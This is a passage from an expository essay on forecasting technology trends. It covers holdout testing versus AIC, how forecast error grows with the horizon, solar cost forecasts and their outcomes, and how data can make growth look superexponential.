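Performance may also not follow a smooth curve. Sood, James and colleagues (2012) proposed the Step And Wait model, in which performance stays level for a time and then jumps. They compared it with eight other models on 25 technologies in six markets, covering 804 technology-years. They found that neither Moore's law nor Kryder's law, its counterpart for magnetic disks, generalises across markets. This conflicts less with the 2013 study than it seems to, because Nagy and colleagues use "Moore's law" to mean an exponential decline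 at any rate and estimate a separate rate for each technology.

The largest tests on withheld data come from outside technology. Since 1982, the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis has organised competitions in which entrants forecast the hidden final part of many series, mostly from business and economics. The third, M3, had 3,003 series, and its organisers concluded that complex statistical methods do not necessarily forecast better than simple ones. In M4, which had 100,000 series, the purely machine-learning entries were all less accurate than a plain average of three simple methods, but the winner combined a simple method with a neural network. Machine-learning methods won M5, which used retail sales at Walmart. Complex methods seem to need many related series to learn from, which a forecaster with 20 data points on a single technology does not have.

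Among simple methods, exponential smoothing has been hard to outperform. It forecasts from past values, giving less weight to older ones. The damped-trend version continues the recent trend, but each yearly step is a fixed fraction of the one before. *Automatic method selection in exponential smoothing* reports that choosing a method for each series, including by information criteria, has not been more accurate on average than always using the damped trend.

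The competitions asked for forecasts of yearly series only six years ahead, so the damped trend's success in them is no evidence that it is more accurate than an undamped trend at forty years. If each yearly step is 0.9 times the last, the damped trend rises by the equivalent of 4.2 years of undamped growth over six years, but only 8.9 over forty. For a technology that doubles every two years, the two forecasts would differ by a factor of almost 50,000 after forty years.

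### The case for using all the data

A holdout, the part of a record that a forecaster withholds for testing, leaves less data for fitting. To test whether it is worth the lost data, Billah, King and colleagues (2006), in *Exponential Smoothing Model Selection for Forecasting*, compared ways of choosing among exponential smoothing methods on simulated data and on series from M3. AIC was the best basis for automatic selection, ahead of accuracy on a withheld part of each series. The advantage may be small, since Snyder and Ord (2009), in *Exponential Smoothing and the Akaike Information Criterion*, describe AIC as working "slightly better, on average" than validation on withheld data.

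In the 20-point example, the cost of a holdout is considerable. Suppose that the trend really does bend upward, with a curvature of 0.0064, twice the threshold at which AIC selects the quadratic. If the forecaster knows the noise variance, the rates are as follows:

| Method of choice | Selects the quadratic when the trend bends | Selects the quadratic when the trend is straight |
|---|---|---|
| AIC on all 20 years | 92% | 16% |
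| Fit to years 1–10, smaller squared error in years 11–20 | 36% | 14% |

The holdout test prevents hardly any false bends and fails to detect most real ones. It correctly shows that a quadratic fitted to the first ten points forecasts the next ten years worse, on average, than a line does, because ten points determine the curvature so poorly. But in year 20 the forecaster has all 20 points, twice as many as the test used for fitting, and a quadratic fitted to those would forecast better than the line.

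Inoue and Kilian (2002) argue in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability* that full-sample and holdout tests have the same rate of false alarms in large samples, provided that the researcher uses the right critical values. Economists often find that one variable predicts another in a full-sample test but not in a holdout test, and many conclude that the full-sample result was spurious. The holdout test may instead have too little power to detect a relation that exists.

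In simulations with one candidate predictor and holdouts that began between 30% and 70% of the way through the sample, full-sample tests had more power than holdout tests in every setting. Further simulations let the researcher search over two predictors and corrected the critical values for the search. The full-sample test for an effect in a known direction still had more power than any holdout test. When the direction was unknown, the full-sample test had more power than tests with a single split, but only sometimes more than rolling-origin tests.

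A holdout does not prevent data mining. Chatfield warned that researchers can keep trying models until one does well on the withheld data. Even if each researcher tests only one model, journals may publish only the successes.

Diebold (2015), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, objects to how researchers use the test that he and Mariano designed to compare forecasts. Such forecasts may come from a survey or from someone's judgement. Most later studies have instead used the test to compare models, by simulating the forecasts each model would have made in the past. Diebold considers full-sample comparisons simpler and more compelling for that purpose. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) point out in a comment that the test would have been far less successful if it had applied only to judgemental forecasts, because data on these are scarce.

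Inoue and Kilian ask whether a predictive relation exists in the population, which they explicitly separate from the question of which model forecasts better. These arguments are strong for the first question. But their proofs assume that the predictors' statistical properties stay the same over time, which rules out the date, the main predictor in a trend curve. Inoue and Kilian also leave open whether holdouts would do better when the models are misspecified or change gradually, as technology trends probably do.

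If a structural break means that a relation held for only part of the sample, a full-sample test will detect the relation given enough data, but a holdout test may not. Inoue and Kilian count this in favour of the full-sample test, and it would help a researcher asking whether processor clock speed ever grew with time. A forecaster in 2010, however, would have learned more from a holdout test covering the years after the 2004 break.

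### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers have a related dispute about whether evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when someone built the theory to accommodate it. In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober (2004) argue that accommodation is defective only when it fails to guard against overfitting.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* describes Hitchcock and Sober's example of two scientists with the same data. Penny Predictor forms her theory from the first part of the data and then accurately predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator has all the data before proposing hers. If the theories are the same, or if an observer can calculate and compare their AIC scores, Hitchcock and Sober see no further reason to prefer Penny's. If the observer does not know what the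 theories are or how the scientists arrived at them, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit, whereas Annie's good fit is no evidence that she avoided overfitting.

Published trend fits usually fall between these cases. Readers can see the formula and its AIC score, but they rarely know how many curves, starting years and data series the analyst tried first. AIC does not penalise that search, so a successful prediction still adds evidence that the score does not provide, as long as the prediction was made before the outcome was known. An analyst who runs a hindcast today already knows that processor clock speeds stalled, and can avoid curves that would have missed the stall. Kurzweil published his formula in 2005, so the graphics cards of 2023 could not have influenced it.

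The philosopher John Worrall argues that data used to set a theory's free parameter support the resulting version only if the theory's core has independent support. On this view, the population record can support a singularity date of 2026 only on the assumption that population growth is hyperbolic. A close fit obtained by adjusting the date is weak evidence for that assumption.

The philosopher Marc Lange doubts that predicting data is in itself better evidence for a hypothesis than fitting the hypothesis to the data afterwards. If someone correctly predicts 99 irregular coin tosses, we have reason to trust their prediction for the hundredth more than one from someone who fitted a hypothesis to the tosses after seeing them. But if the tosses simply alternate between heads and tails, the difference nearly disappears, because anyone can see the pattern. A long straight line on a logarithmic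 chart resembles the alternating tosses, so it matters little whether the person who extends it predicted the earlier points. It matters more for an upward bend that depends on a few recent points, which is more like the irregular sequence.

Accommodation may even have an advantage over prediction. *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* (Dellsén, 2025), quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that accommodated data are less likely to have been manipulated, since nobody had a prediction to protect while collecting them. In technology forecasting, people can favour a prediction without fabricating data, by choosing a measure that suits it, as the disagreement over which operations count in Kurzweil's forecast shows. A forecaster who wants credit for a prediction should therefore specify in advance how to score it.

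### Ten-year tests and forty-year forecasts

AIC's advantage in the 20-point example depends on the true trend being either a line or a quadratic, with independent noise. If every candidate is wrong, a hindcast still measures how large the errors have been, which AIC's ranking does not. Those errors combine the effects of noise, a wrong functional form and any changes in the trend during the record. If only half of the later values fall inside a model's 95% bands, the forecaster knows that the bands are too narrow, even if she cannot tell why.

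Tests on withheld data apply only to horizons that the record covers. In the earlier logistic example, an exponential extended from year 20 is 31% too high in year 30. That error is about as large as the scatter of a single measurement, so the exponential would probably pass a ten-year test. In year 60 it is too high by a factor of about 10,500.

A longer test would help, but even forty years may not be enough. Von Foerster's hyperbola forecast the level of world population well for forty years, then failed badly within the next twenty.

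Few technology records allow even that much testing. The longest of the 62 records in the 2013 study covers 39 years. If the first forecast is made in year 5, that record allows a test of only one forecast 34 years ahead and none 40 years ahead. A ten-year record allows no tests beyond five years ahead. To give an error range for a 40-year forecast, a forecaster therefore has to assume how errors grow with the horizon and extrapolate them along with the trend.

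## How forecast error grows with the forecast horizon

The likely error of a 40-year forecast depends on how long shocks last. If a technology's cost soon returns to its old trend after a bad year, errors grow slowly with the horizon. If it never returns, errors grow faster because each further year adds another lasting, unpredictable shock.

### Temporary and permanent shocks

Farmer and Lafond contrast two noise models for the same exponential trend. Let y_t be the logarithm of unit cost in year t, and μ its average yearly change, which is negative when costs fall. In the first model, costs scatter around a fixed line:

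y_t = y₀ + μt + e_t

The deviations e_t are independent, so a year of expensive raw materials has no effect on the next year's cost. The second model is a random walk with drift:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

In the second model, each year's cost starts from the actual cost of the year before, so the shock n_t stays in the series permanently. The two models differ only in how noise enters. The cost in year 40 contains a single shock under the first model and the sum of 40 shocks under the second.

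The models also start their forecasts from different costs. In 2013, Nagy and colleagues used a fixed line to forecast the cost of solar electricity. Costs had recently risen above the line, so their forecast for the first year was far below the last observed cost, where a random walk would have started. They kept the fixed line partly because earlier work had used it and partly because its errors were more stable. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk forecasts more accurately on average, especially over short horizons. Most of their series are too short to test directly, with statistics, whether shocks are permanent, so the main evidence for the random walk is its forecasting record.

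Choosing the wrong model distorts the error bands more than the forecasts. Suppose costs follow a random walk with yearly shocks of typical size 0.15, and a forecaster fits a fixed line to 21 yearly costs. A random walk wanders slowly, and the slope of the fitted line adjusts to match it, so the residuals are small. The usual error formula also treats the residuals as independent, which makes the slope look much more certain than it is. The table gives one standard deviation of the forecast error as a factor above or below the forecast.

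| Years ahead | Fixed line, error according to its own formula | Fixed line, actual error | Random walk, actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 40 | 1.5 | 5.9 | 5.2 |

The line forecasts almost as well as the random walk. But 20 years ahead, a 95% prediction band would contain the outcome only about 40% of the time.

### Deriving the error formula

The last column follows from a formula that Farmer and Lafond derive in a few steps. The forecaster has m past yearly changes and estimates the drift by their average, μ̂. This average equals the total change over the record divided by m, so it depends only on the first and last observations. To forecast τ years ahead, she adds τ times μ̂ to the latest value. The error is then

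τ(μ − μ̂) + n_(t+1) + … + n_(t+τ)

The first term is the error in the estimated drift, repeated every year. If yearly changes have a standard deviation of K, called the volatility, an average of m of them has a variance of K²/m. Multiplying the drift error by τ multiplies its variance by τ², which gives K²τ²/m. The remaining terms are τ independent future shocks with a total variance of K²τ. Past and future shocks are independent, so the two variances add up:

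error variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

For m = 20 and K = 0.15, the formula gives:

| Years ahead | Future shocks, τ | Drift uncertainty, τ²/m | One standard deviation | 95% band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5 | factor of 1.8 | factor of 3.1 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | factor of 2.6 | factor of 6.4 |
| 40 | 40 | 80 | factor of 5.2 | factor of 25 |

Future shocks and drift uncertainty contribute equally to the forecast error when the horizon is as long as the record. At much shorter horizons, future shocks dominate and the log error grows with the square root of the horizon. At much longer horizons, drift uncertainty dominates and the log error grows almost in proportion to the horizon. A longer record reduces only the drift uncertainty. Even with an infinitely long record, one standard deviation of forecast error at 40 years would be a factor of 2.6.

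Technologies that improve faster tend to be more volatile, so their forecasts tend to have wider error bands. Across their data, Farmer and Lafond found that K was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly log rate of improvement. For a technology improving at a log rate of 0.5 a year, as transistors did, the formula gives a K of 0.40, although the actual K for transistors was lower, at 0.24. With a K of 0.40 and 20 past changes, one standard deviation of forecast error at 40 years is a factor of 80.

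### Unknown volatility and correlated shocks

The formula treats K as known, but the forecaster has to estimate it from the same m changes. If those changes varied unusually little, her band will be too narrow. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond replace the normal distribution with a Student t-distribution, which has heavier tails. The average squared error, measured in units of the estimated K², rises by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is about 1.12 when m is 20 and 2 when m is 5. In the example, the 95% band at 40 years widens from a factor of 25 to a factor of 31.

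Correlation between successive shocks matters more. Farmer and Lafond let part of each year's shock carry over into the next year's change:

y_t − y_(t−1) = μ + v_t + θv_(t−1)

If θ is positive, a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another. Some of this correlation may come from how the data are recorded, since averaging a random walk over each calendar year correlates neighbouring changes. For long records and horizons, a positive θ multiplies the error variance by about (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²), which is 1.9 at θ = 0.63, the value that best matched the hindcasts. In the example, this raises one standard deviation from 1.8 to 2.2 at 10 years, from 2.6 to 3.6 at 20 years, and from 5.2 to 9.3 at 40 years.

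### The test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting the costs of 53 technologies. They fitted the drift and volatility to only six years of data at a time, to leave as many later years as possible for testing, and made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. They divided each error by the estimated volatility so that errors could be compared across technologies as different as milk and transistors. Because many of the forecasts overlapped, their errors could be correlated, so Farmer and Lafond simulated thousands of data sets with the same structure and checked whether the real errors looked like the simulated ones.

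The errors grew with the horizon roughly as τ + τ²/m predicts. With independent shocks, however, the predicted squared errors were about half as large as the real ones. Setting θ to 0.63 made the predicted and real values match at almost every horizon. The errors then also fit the predicted Student distribution. Between 16% and 21% of the simulated data sets deviated from it by more than the real data did, depending on how the deviation was measured.

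This agreement is only partly independent evidence, because Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to match the size of the errors. Still, a single value could easily have failed to fit all 20 horizons. A greater concern is that averaging the θ values of the individual technologies gives only 0.25, which the test rejects. The lower figure may be wrong, because such short series give poor estimates of θ. The higher one may also be compensating for something the model leaves out, such as changes in the drift. Farmer and Lafond could not determine whether the model was correctly specified.

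The choice of technologies probably helped too. The sample started with 66 technologies and excluded 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly over the full record. A forecaster partway through that record could not have known which ones to exclude. Even among the remaining 53, progress at long horizons tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although this bias was not statistically significant up to 11 years ahead.

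Farmer and Lafond report that including horizons of up to 73 years did not change the results significantly. But because fitting requires six years of data, every forecast more than 34 years ahead comes from a single series, for American milk. The test therefore supports the bands at 10 and 20 years much better than at 40.

### Error bands for experience curves

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, extended the method to Wright's law, in which costs fall with cumulative production. They relate each year's change in log cost to that year's growth in log cumulative production, X, and let the remaining shocks accumulate as before. If σ is the typical size of those shocks, the error variance is

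σ²(τ + (sum of future X)² / sum of past X²)

When production grows at a constant rate throughout, the fraction reduces to τ²/m and the formula is the same as Farmer and Lafond's. If future production grows twice as fast as in the past, the fraction is four times as large. With m = 20 and σ = 0.15, this raises one standard deviation at 20 years from a factor of 2.6 to 4.5. A plan to expand production quickly therefore lowers the forecast cost but makes the forecast less certain, because it extrapolates the curve further beyond the data.

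The errors in hindcasts of 51 technologies were compatible with this model. As in the 2013 hindcasts, Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than an exponential trend in time, even though its forecasts used actual later production figures.

The bands leave out both errors in forecasting production and uncertainty about how to set up the experience curve. *The structure of technological learning* examined electrolysers, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen, and found that defensible models with the same learning rate can give materially different cost projections. One modelling choice is whether to assume that experience in one region lowers costs in another.

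### Solar forecasts and what followed

In 2013, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from residential solar panels, without storage, would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 (range 3 to 12 cents) and 2 cents in 2030 (range 0.4 to 11 cents). The ranges show typical errors, not 95% limits, so a cost somewhat outside them would not refute the method.

The two central figures imply that costs fall by about 10% a year, but *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) reports that the investment cost of solar systems fell by 15% a year between 2010 and 2020. If the cost of residential electricity had started on the fitted line in 2009 and fallen at that rate, it would have been about 3.4 cents in 2020, near the bottom of the range. It actually started above the line, so the same rate would have led to a higher cost, possibly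 closer to 6 cents.

This is a better test of the forecast rate than of the forecast level. The cost of a kilowatt-hour also depends on sunshine, interest rates and local installation costs, so a strict score would require a 2020 figure for residential systems based on the same assumptions as the historical series.

Farmer and Lafond forecast the price of modules alone, starting from $0.82 per watt in 2013. Their model gives a median of about $0.41 for 2020, in 2013 dollars, with a 95% range of roughly $0.13 to $1.30. If module prices fell at the 15% rate of whole systems, they reached about $0.26, less than one standard deviation below the median. This check is only approximate because module and system prices fall at different rates, and the 15% average includes three years before the forecast began. The range also spans a factor of ten, so an outcome inside it is a modest success. For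 2030, the median is about $0.15, with a 5% chance that modules will cost more than in 2013.

### Statistical forecasts, energy models and experts

Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of solar costs from nine teams that build large models of energy and the economy. On average, the teams projected that the cost of solar systems would fall by 2.6% a year from 2010 to 2020, and every projection was for a fall of less than 6% a year. The average projection amounts to a 23% fall over the decade, but costs actually fell by about 80%. A 2010 forecast that simply applied Wright's law came far closer to the actual costs in 2020.

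The comparison is a little unfair, because modelling teams call their results projections to indicate that they are not meant as forecasts. But the errors came from two constraints in many of the models, a limit on how fast a technology can spread and a floor on its cost. Both raise projected costs, and solar costs have since fallen below several of those floors.

When Way and colleagues applied the experience-curve method to past data on solar, wind and batteries, most later costs fell inside its 95% bands. Forecasts for electrolysers were less accurate because the record was short and volatile, but the bands were correspondingly wide. These hindcasts also used actual later production.

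Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, scored statistical and expert forecasts from various past years for six energy technologies against costs in 2019. The statistical ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the statistical medians were closer to it. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, note that reviews of past expert forecasts also often find serious overconfidence, with outcomes too frequently outside the stated ranges.

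According to *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition*, a database of 1,100 expert forecasts implied that battery packs would cost around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Prices reached that level in 2024.

Experts may still be useful where a technology is too new to have a cost record. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much each unit has to be customised. The forecaster then looks up how quickly similar technologies became cheaper. In tests on concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar panels, the method's cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%.

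Although the statistical methods were more accurate than the experts, both underestimated progress in almost all of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues attribute this to structural change across the energy sector, driven by widespread policies and social and market forces. Co-author Laura Diaz Anadon cautioned in an interview with CMCC, a climate research centre, that the study covered one period and a group of correlated technologies. Shared policies can make forecasts for all of them miss in the same direction, so six technologies provide less evidence than six independent tests would.

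### When the average rate is not constant

The bands above assume that a technology's average rate of progress stays constant, but sometimes it changes abruptly. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of the cost of launching payloads into orbit, reports evidence that learning has been faster since 2010. Farmer and Lafond's data contain such breaks, so the value of θ they matched to their hindcasts partly reflects the errors that breaks typically cause within 20 years. That value cannot allow for larger or more frequent breaks than those in the sample.

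Gradual changes in the rate are harder to notice. Suppose that μ follows a random walk and typically moves by 0.01, or about one percentage point, each year. In the example with m = 20 and K = 0.15, this would add less than 2% to the variance of the yearly changes, too little to detect in so short a record. Yet it would add about 30% to the variance of the forecast error at 10 years and 60% at 20, and would more than double it at 40. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that a varying drift can make squared errors grow faster than τ². They saw no strong sign of this in their hindcasts, but the effect would be largest at horizons they could barely test.

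A forecaster who suspects that progress is speeding up might estimate the acceleration and include it in the forecast. Suppose she lets the expected yearly change itself change by a constant amount g per year, and estimates g from the same 20 changes. Its standard error is 0.0058, or about 0.6 percentage points a year. The error in g affects each future change in proportion to that change's distance from the middle of the record. Added up over τ years, it shifts the forecast by

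(error in g) · τ(τ + m)/2

At long horizons, the forecast error caused by misestimating the acceleration grows with the square of the horizon, while the error from misestimating the drift grows in proportion to the horizon. With the other sources of error included, one standard deviation is a factor of 2.9 at 10 years, 12 at 20 years and about 1,300 at 40 years. For a forecast that uses a constant rate, it is a factor of 5.2 at 40 years. The 40-year forecast with acceleration is therefore practically useless, even if the acceleration is real and constant.

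## How a trend can look superexponential without a lasting cause

An upward bend on a logarithmic chart has three possible explanations, and only the third justifies extending a superexponential curve. First, the growth rate may never have changed, and random noise happened to push the data down in the middle of the record and up at its ends. Second, growth may have moved once from one steady rate to a higher one. Third, some process may keep raising the growth rate, as when knowledge helps people to produce more knowledge.

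Mistaking a one-off acceleration for a continuing one can cause large forecast errors. Suppose a technology doubles every four years in the first half of a 20-year record and every two years from then on. The best-fitting quadratic stays within 13% of the true trend at every measurement, which is less than the typical scatter in the 20-point example, but by year 40 its forecast is about 110 times too high. AIC does little to prevent this error. Excluding any gain from fitting noise, the correct curve, which has a corner at year 10, improves the log-likelihood by only about 0.4 units, while the AIC penalty for the break date is a full unit.

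### Noise that persists

The false-bend rates calculated earlier assumed independent noise. Often a deviation from the trend carries over into the next year:

e_t = r · e_(t−1) + new shock

If the autocorrelation r is 0.5 and a machine is 30% ahead of the trend one year, the following year will be about 15% ahead on average, and the year after that 7 or 8%. Deviations in neighbouring years therefore tend to be on the same side of the trend, and a few years of them can look like part of a curve.

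In a long record, autocorrelation r in the noise multiplies the variance of the estimated curvature by about (1 + r)/(1 − r), which is 3 when r is 0.5. The scatter around the curve is no larger than it would be with independent noise, so a forecaster who assumes independence does not notice and calculates a standard error that is too small by a factor of √3. AIC selects the quadratic when the estimated curvature is more than 1.41 of these calculated standard errors from zero. That is only 0.82 true standard errors, so AIC selects the quadratic by chance 41% of the time instead of 16%.

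The table shows approximately how often each criterion selects a quadratic when the true trend is straight. Half of these false quadratics curve upward.

| Noise | AIC, 20 points | BIC, 20 points | AIC, 100 points | BIC, 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 16% | 8% | 16% | 3% |
| Autocorrelation of 0.5 | 41% | 32% | 41% | 22% |
| Random walk with drift | 70% | 60% | 85% | 80% |

The random walk is the extreme case because every shock is permanent. More data make the problem worse for a random walk, because the series strays further from its trend as the record gets longer. The bottom row matters for technology because Farmer and Lafond found that a random walk with drift forecasts technology costs better than a fixed trend does.

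Nelson and Kang (1981), in *Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series*, showed that subtracting a fitted straight line from a random walk leaves residuals that look like a cycle whose period is 0.83 of the length of the record, however long the record is. About 1.2 cycles fit into the record, so the residuals can easily form a single trough with high ends, which a quadratic will match. In a companion paper, *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, Nelson and Kang report that regressing a random walk with no trend on time yields an R² of about 0.44, so time appears to explain about 44% of the variation even though the series does not depend on it.

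Persistent noise produces residuals that keep the same sign for years. Phillips and Durlauf (1988), in *Trends versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis*, found that standard F tests fail to separate trends from random walks, but that the Durbin-Watson statistic, which measures how similar neighbouring residuals are, helps. This pattern is harder to detect in short records. With 20 points, a true autocorrelation of 0.5 appears as only about 0.3 in the residuals of a fitted line, because the line fits some of the slow movement. The standard error of that estimate is about 0.2, so a forecaster could easily conclude that there is no autocorrelation.

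The debate over whether global warming has sped up since the 1970s shows the difficulty in real data. Temperature is plotted in degrees rather than on a log scale, but the statistical question of whether a straight line has bent is the same. In *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024) fitted piecewise straight lines to four temperature records. When they treated the yearly deviations as independent, they found several changes after 1970, including an acceleration in 2012. When they allowed for autocorrelation, they found no change after the 1970s in any of the four records.

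Allowing for autocorrelation can also hide a real acceleration. In the 20-point example with a true curvature of 0.0064, AIC detected the curvature 92% of the time under independent noise. With an autocorrelation of 0.5 and a correctly widened threshold, the detection rate drops to about 60%. Foster and Rahmstorf argued in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly* (2026) that noise had hidden an acceleration in the temperature records. They repeated the 2024 test with an extra year of data and again found nothing significant. After they estimated and subtracted the effects of El Niño, volcanic eruptions and the sun, the same test found a break in 2013 or 2014 with over 99% confidence in all five data sets they used. They acknowledge that the subtraction is imperfect. Robert Lund, a co-author of the 2024 study, remained less sure that warming had sped up, according to Live Science's *The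 warming trend nearly doubled after 2014*.

Even if Foster and Rahmstorf are right, their result does not establish a continuing acceleration. They tested a quadratic and a line with one corner, and both beat the straight line. For NASA's data, the present warming rate is 0.27°C per decade under the quadratic and 0.36°C under the cornered line, but only the quadratic has the rate continuing to rise. The leading explanation for the acceleration is a fall in the air pollution that had been reflecting sunlight. That would be a one-off acceleration, because pollution cannot fall below zero.

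An analyst can also mistake a real break for persistent noise. If the model omits the break, the residuals will persist on either side of it and look like autocorrelation. Grantham, Clarke and Shi (2026), in *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection*, discuss this trade-off between extra breaks and larger autocorrelation. *Changepoint Detection* (2021), a study of temperatures in central England, chose a model with several trend shifts and uncorrelated noise and rejected one with long-lasting correlations. That comparison needs a long record, and the study adds that the number of breaks is less reliable when several models have similar penalised scores.

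### Sums and envelopes of exponentials

An aggregate can accelerate even though none of its parts does. Take the quantity

y(t) = e^(0.1t) + 0.01 · e^(0.3t)

which could be the output of an old industry growing at 10% a year and a new one, at first a hundredth of the size, growing at 30%. The growth rate of the total is the average of the two rates, weighted by each industry's share of the total. As the faster industry's share rises, so does the average.

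| Year | Share of the faster industry | Growth rate of the total | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10.2% | 6.8 years |
| 10 | 7% | 11.4% | 6.1 years |
| 20 | 35% | 17.1% | 4.1 years |
| 23 | 50% | 20.0% | 3.5 years |
| 30 | 80% | 26.0% | 2.7 years |
| 40 | 97% | 29.4% | 2.4 years |

The growth rate can never exceed 30%, but in year 23 it is rising at its fastest, by one percentage point a year. A forecaster who extends that rise expects growth of 40% a year by year 43 and a level about twice the true one.

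Every sum of exponentials with different growth rates behaves like this. If the parts have growth rates kᵢ and shares sᵢ, and the total grows at rate g, then g changes at the speed

g′ = Σ sᵢ · (kᵢ − g)²

which is the variance of the growth rates, weighted by share. A variance cannot be negative, so the sum always bends upward on a logarithmic scale.

The upper envelope, which follows whichever exponential is highest at the time, bends upward on a logarithmic chart too. Each exponential is a straight line on that chart, and one line can overtake another only if it is steeper. The performance of the best available technology is such an envelope if the rival technologies have all been improving steadily from the start.

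If a mixture produced the acceleration, each industry or technology should follow its own straight line when plotted separately, and the acceleration should end once the fastest-growing one dominates. The acceleration is hard to see at first. In year 0 of the example, the new industry already grows three times as fast as the old one but adds only 0.2 percentage points to total growth.

When a total cost is the sum of parts that fall at different rates, the trend bends the other way, and the decline slows. Suppose a system costs $1.00, of which $0.90 is hardware that gets 15% cheaper each year and $0.10 is labour that never gets cheaper. The total falls by 13.5% a year at first, but by under 5% a year after 20 years, when labour makes up most of the cost. Faster progress in hardware could then go unnoticed in the price of the whole system.

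### One-off accelerations in economic history

The largest application of this idea is to world output. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted a sum of four exponentials to 54 estimates of world product going back two million years. The exponentials had doubling times of 230,000 years for hunting, 860 years for farming, 58 years for a mode he found hard to interpret, and 15 years for industry. The average error was 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which had a singularity in 2004, still in the future when he wrote. The comparison somewhat favours his model because it has eight adjustable parameters, several more than a hyperbola.

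Hanson then combined the modes with a more flexible formula:

(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

With a = 1 this is the ordinary sum, and as a grows it approaches the upper envelope. Three modes now fit as well as four had before, with an average error of 1.7%. But the doubling time of the industrial mode fell from 15 years to 6.3, because in this version the transition to industry was still under way. Two models that fit the same history almost equally well therefore predict different growth rates for the world economy, even if no new mode ever appears.

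Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, objects that a sum of exponentials, taken literally, implies that the growth processes behind farming and industry already existed among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, at levels too small to measure. In his own model, the growth rate rises roughly in proportion to output raised to the power 0.55. He bases his case for continuing acceleration on theory as well as statistics. If output feeds back into all the inputs of production, including technology, standard growth models produce acceleration almost automatically, and they produce steady growth only when the economist assumes it.

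The record of the last two centuries fits that theory badly. Roodman himself notes that output per person in the United States has grown at a nearly constant 1.7% a year since 1820. In a comment on Garfinkel's *Does economic history point toward a singularity?* (2020), he accepts that growth may have accelerated in episodes and gives significant weight to the possibility that these episodes are all over.

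Productivity may even grow more slowly than an exponential between episodes. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that the combined productivity of labour and capital rises by constant amounts, not constant percentages, and that the yearly gain stepped up around 1650, 1830 and 1930. On a logarithmic chart, this history bends upward at each step and flattens in between. A smooth curve through all four centuries would show steady acceleration. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that professional forecasts also fit the additive model better than the exponential one.

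One-off accelerations can still add up to a continuing one if something keeps causing them. Hanson treated the past transitions between growth modes as samples and suggested that the next mode might arrive within a century and double the economy in weeks. Roodman points out that a cascade of such modes would still end in a singularity. The disagreement is therefore about whether a mechanism for new modes exists, and three or four past transitions are very few to infer one from.

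### Stacked S-curves

When a new S-curve grows out of the plateau of an old one, the trend bends upward on a logarithmic scale, which a single logistic curve never does.

Suppose an old technology has levelled off at 1 unit of output. A new one starts at 0.01 units, initially grows at 30% a year and has a ceiling of 100 units. Total output grows at 0.3% a year in year 0, 5% in year 10 and 23% in year 20. A record that stops there looks superexponential, but growth peaks at about 25% in year 23 and is below 2% by year 40.

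If further technologies follow, the long-run trend depends on when they arrive and how high their ceilings are. If a new technology arrives every ten years and each ceiling is ten times the previous one, the long-run trend is a plain exponential, even though each technology follows an S-curve. If the ceilings rise in the same way but each gap after the first ten years is 10% shorter than the one before, the gaps add up to only 100 years and the long-run trend is hyperbolic. Evidence of many past S-curves is therefore not enough to establish the long-run shape. One participant in the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity* similarly argued that many small S-curves can also add up to one big S-curve.

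A sign that an acceleration has no lasting cause is that growth in the older technologies slows while the total speeds up. A succession of technologies can also hide a lasting acceleration. If successors are arriving ever faster but the record ends on a plateau, the latest data will show a slowdown.

### How the data are put together

Many technology trends, including the six computing series of Nagy and colleagues, use only record-breaking data points, and *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* adopts a definition of long-term trends that does the same. How high the records are depends on how many machines the analyst has looked at. If the performance of machines in a given year has a standard deviation of 0.3 on the natural-log scale, the best of 100 will on average be about 2.1 times as good as a typical one. Suppose that one machine per year survives in the archives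 for the first ten years, and that coverage then grows until the analyst has 100 machines for year 20. The record rises by an extra factor of 2.1 over the second ten years, which adds about seven percentage points to annual growth even though progress has not sped up.

In the 20-point example, a rise of about seven percentage points in the yearly growth rate halfway through the record creates enough curvature for AIC to select the quadratic.

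A series that includes only record-setting machines also hides stagnation. It has no points for the years since the last record, and its final point is always a new high. An analyst can check for this by plotting all machines, or at least by counting how many machines each record was drawn from. Such a series can hide progress too, because one machine far ahead of its time conceals all improvement below its level until another machine beats it.

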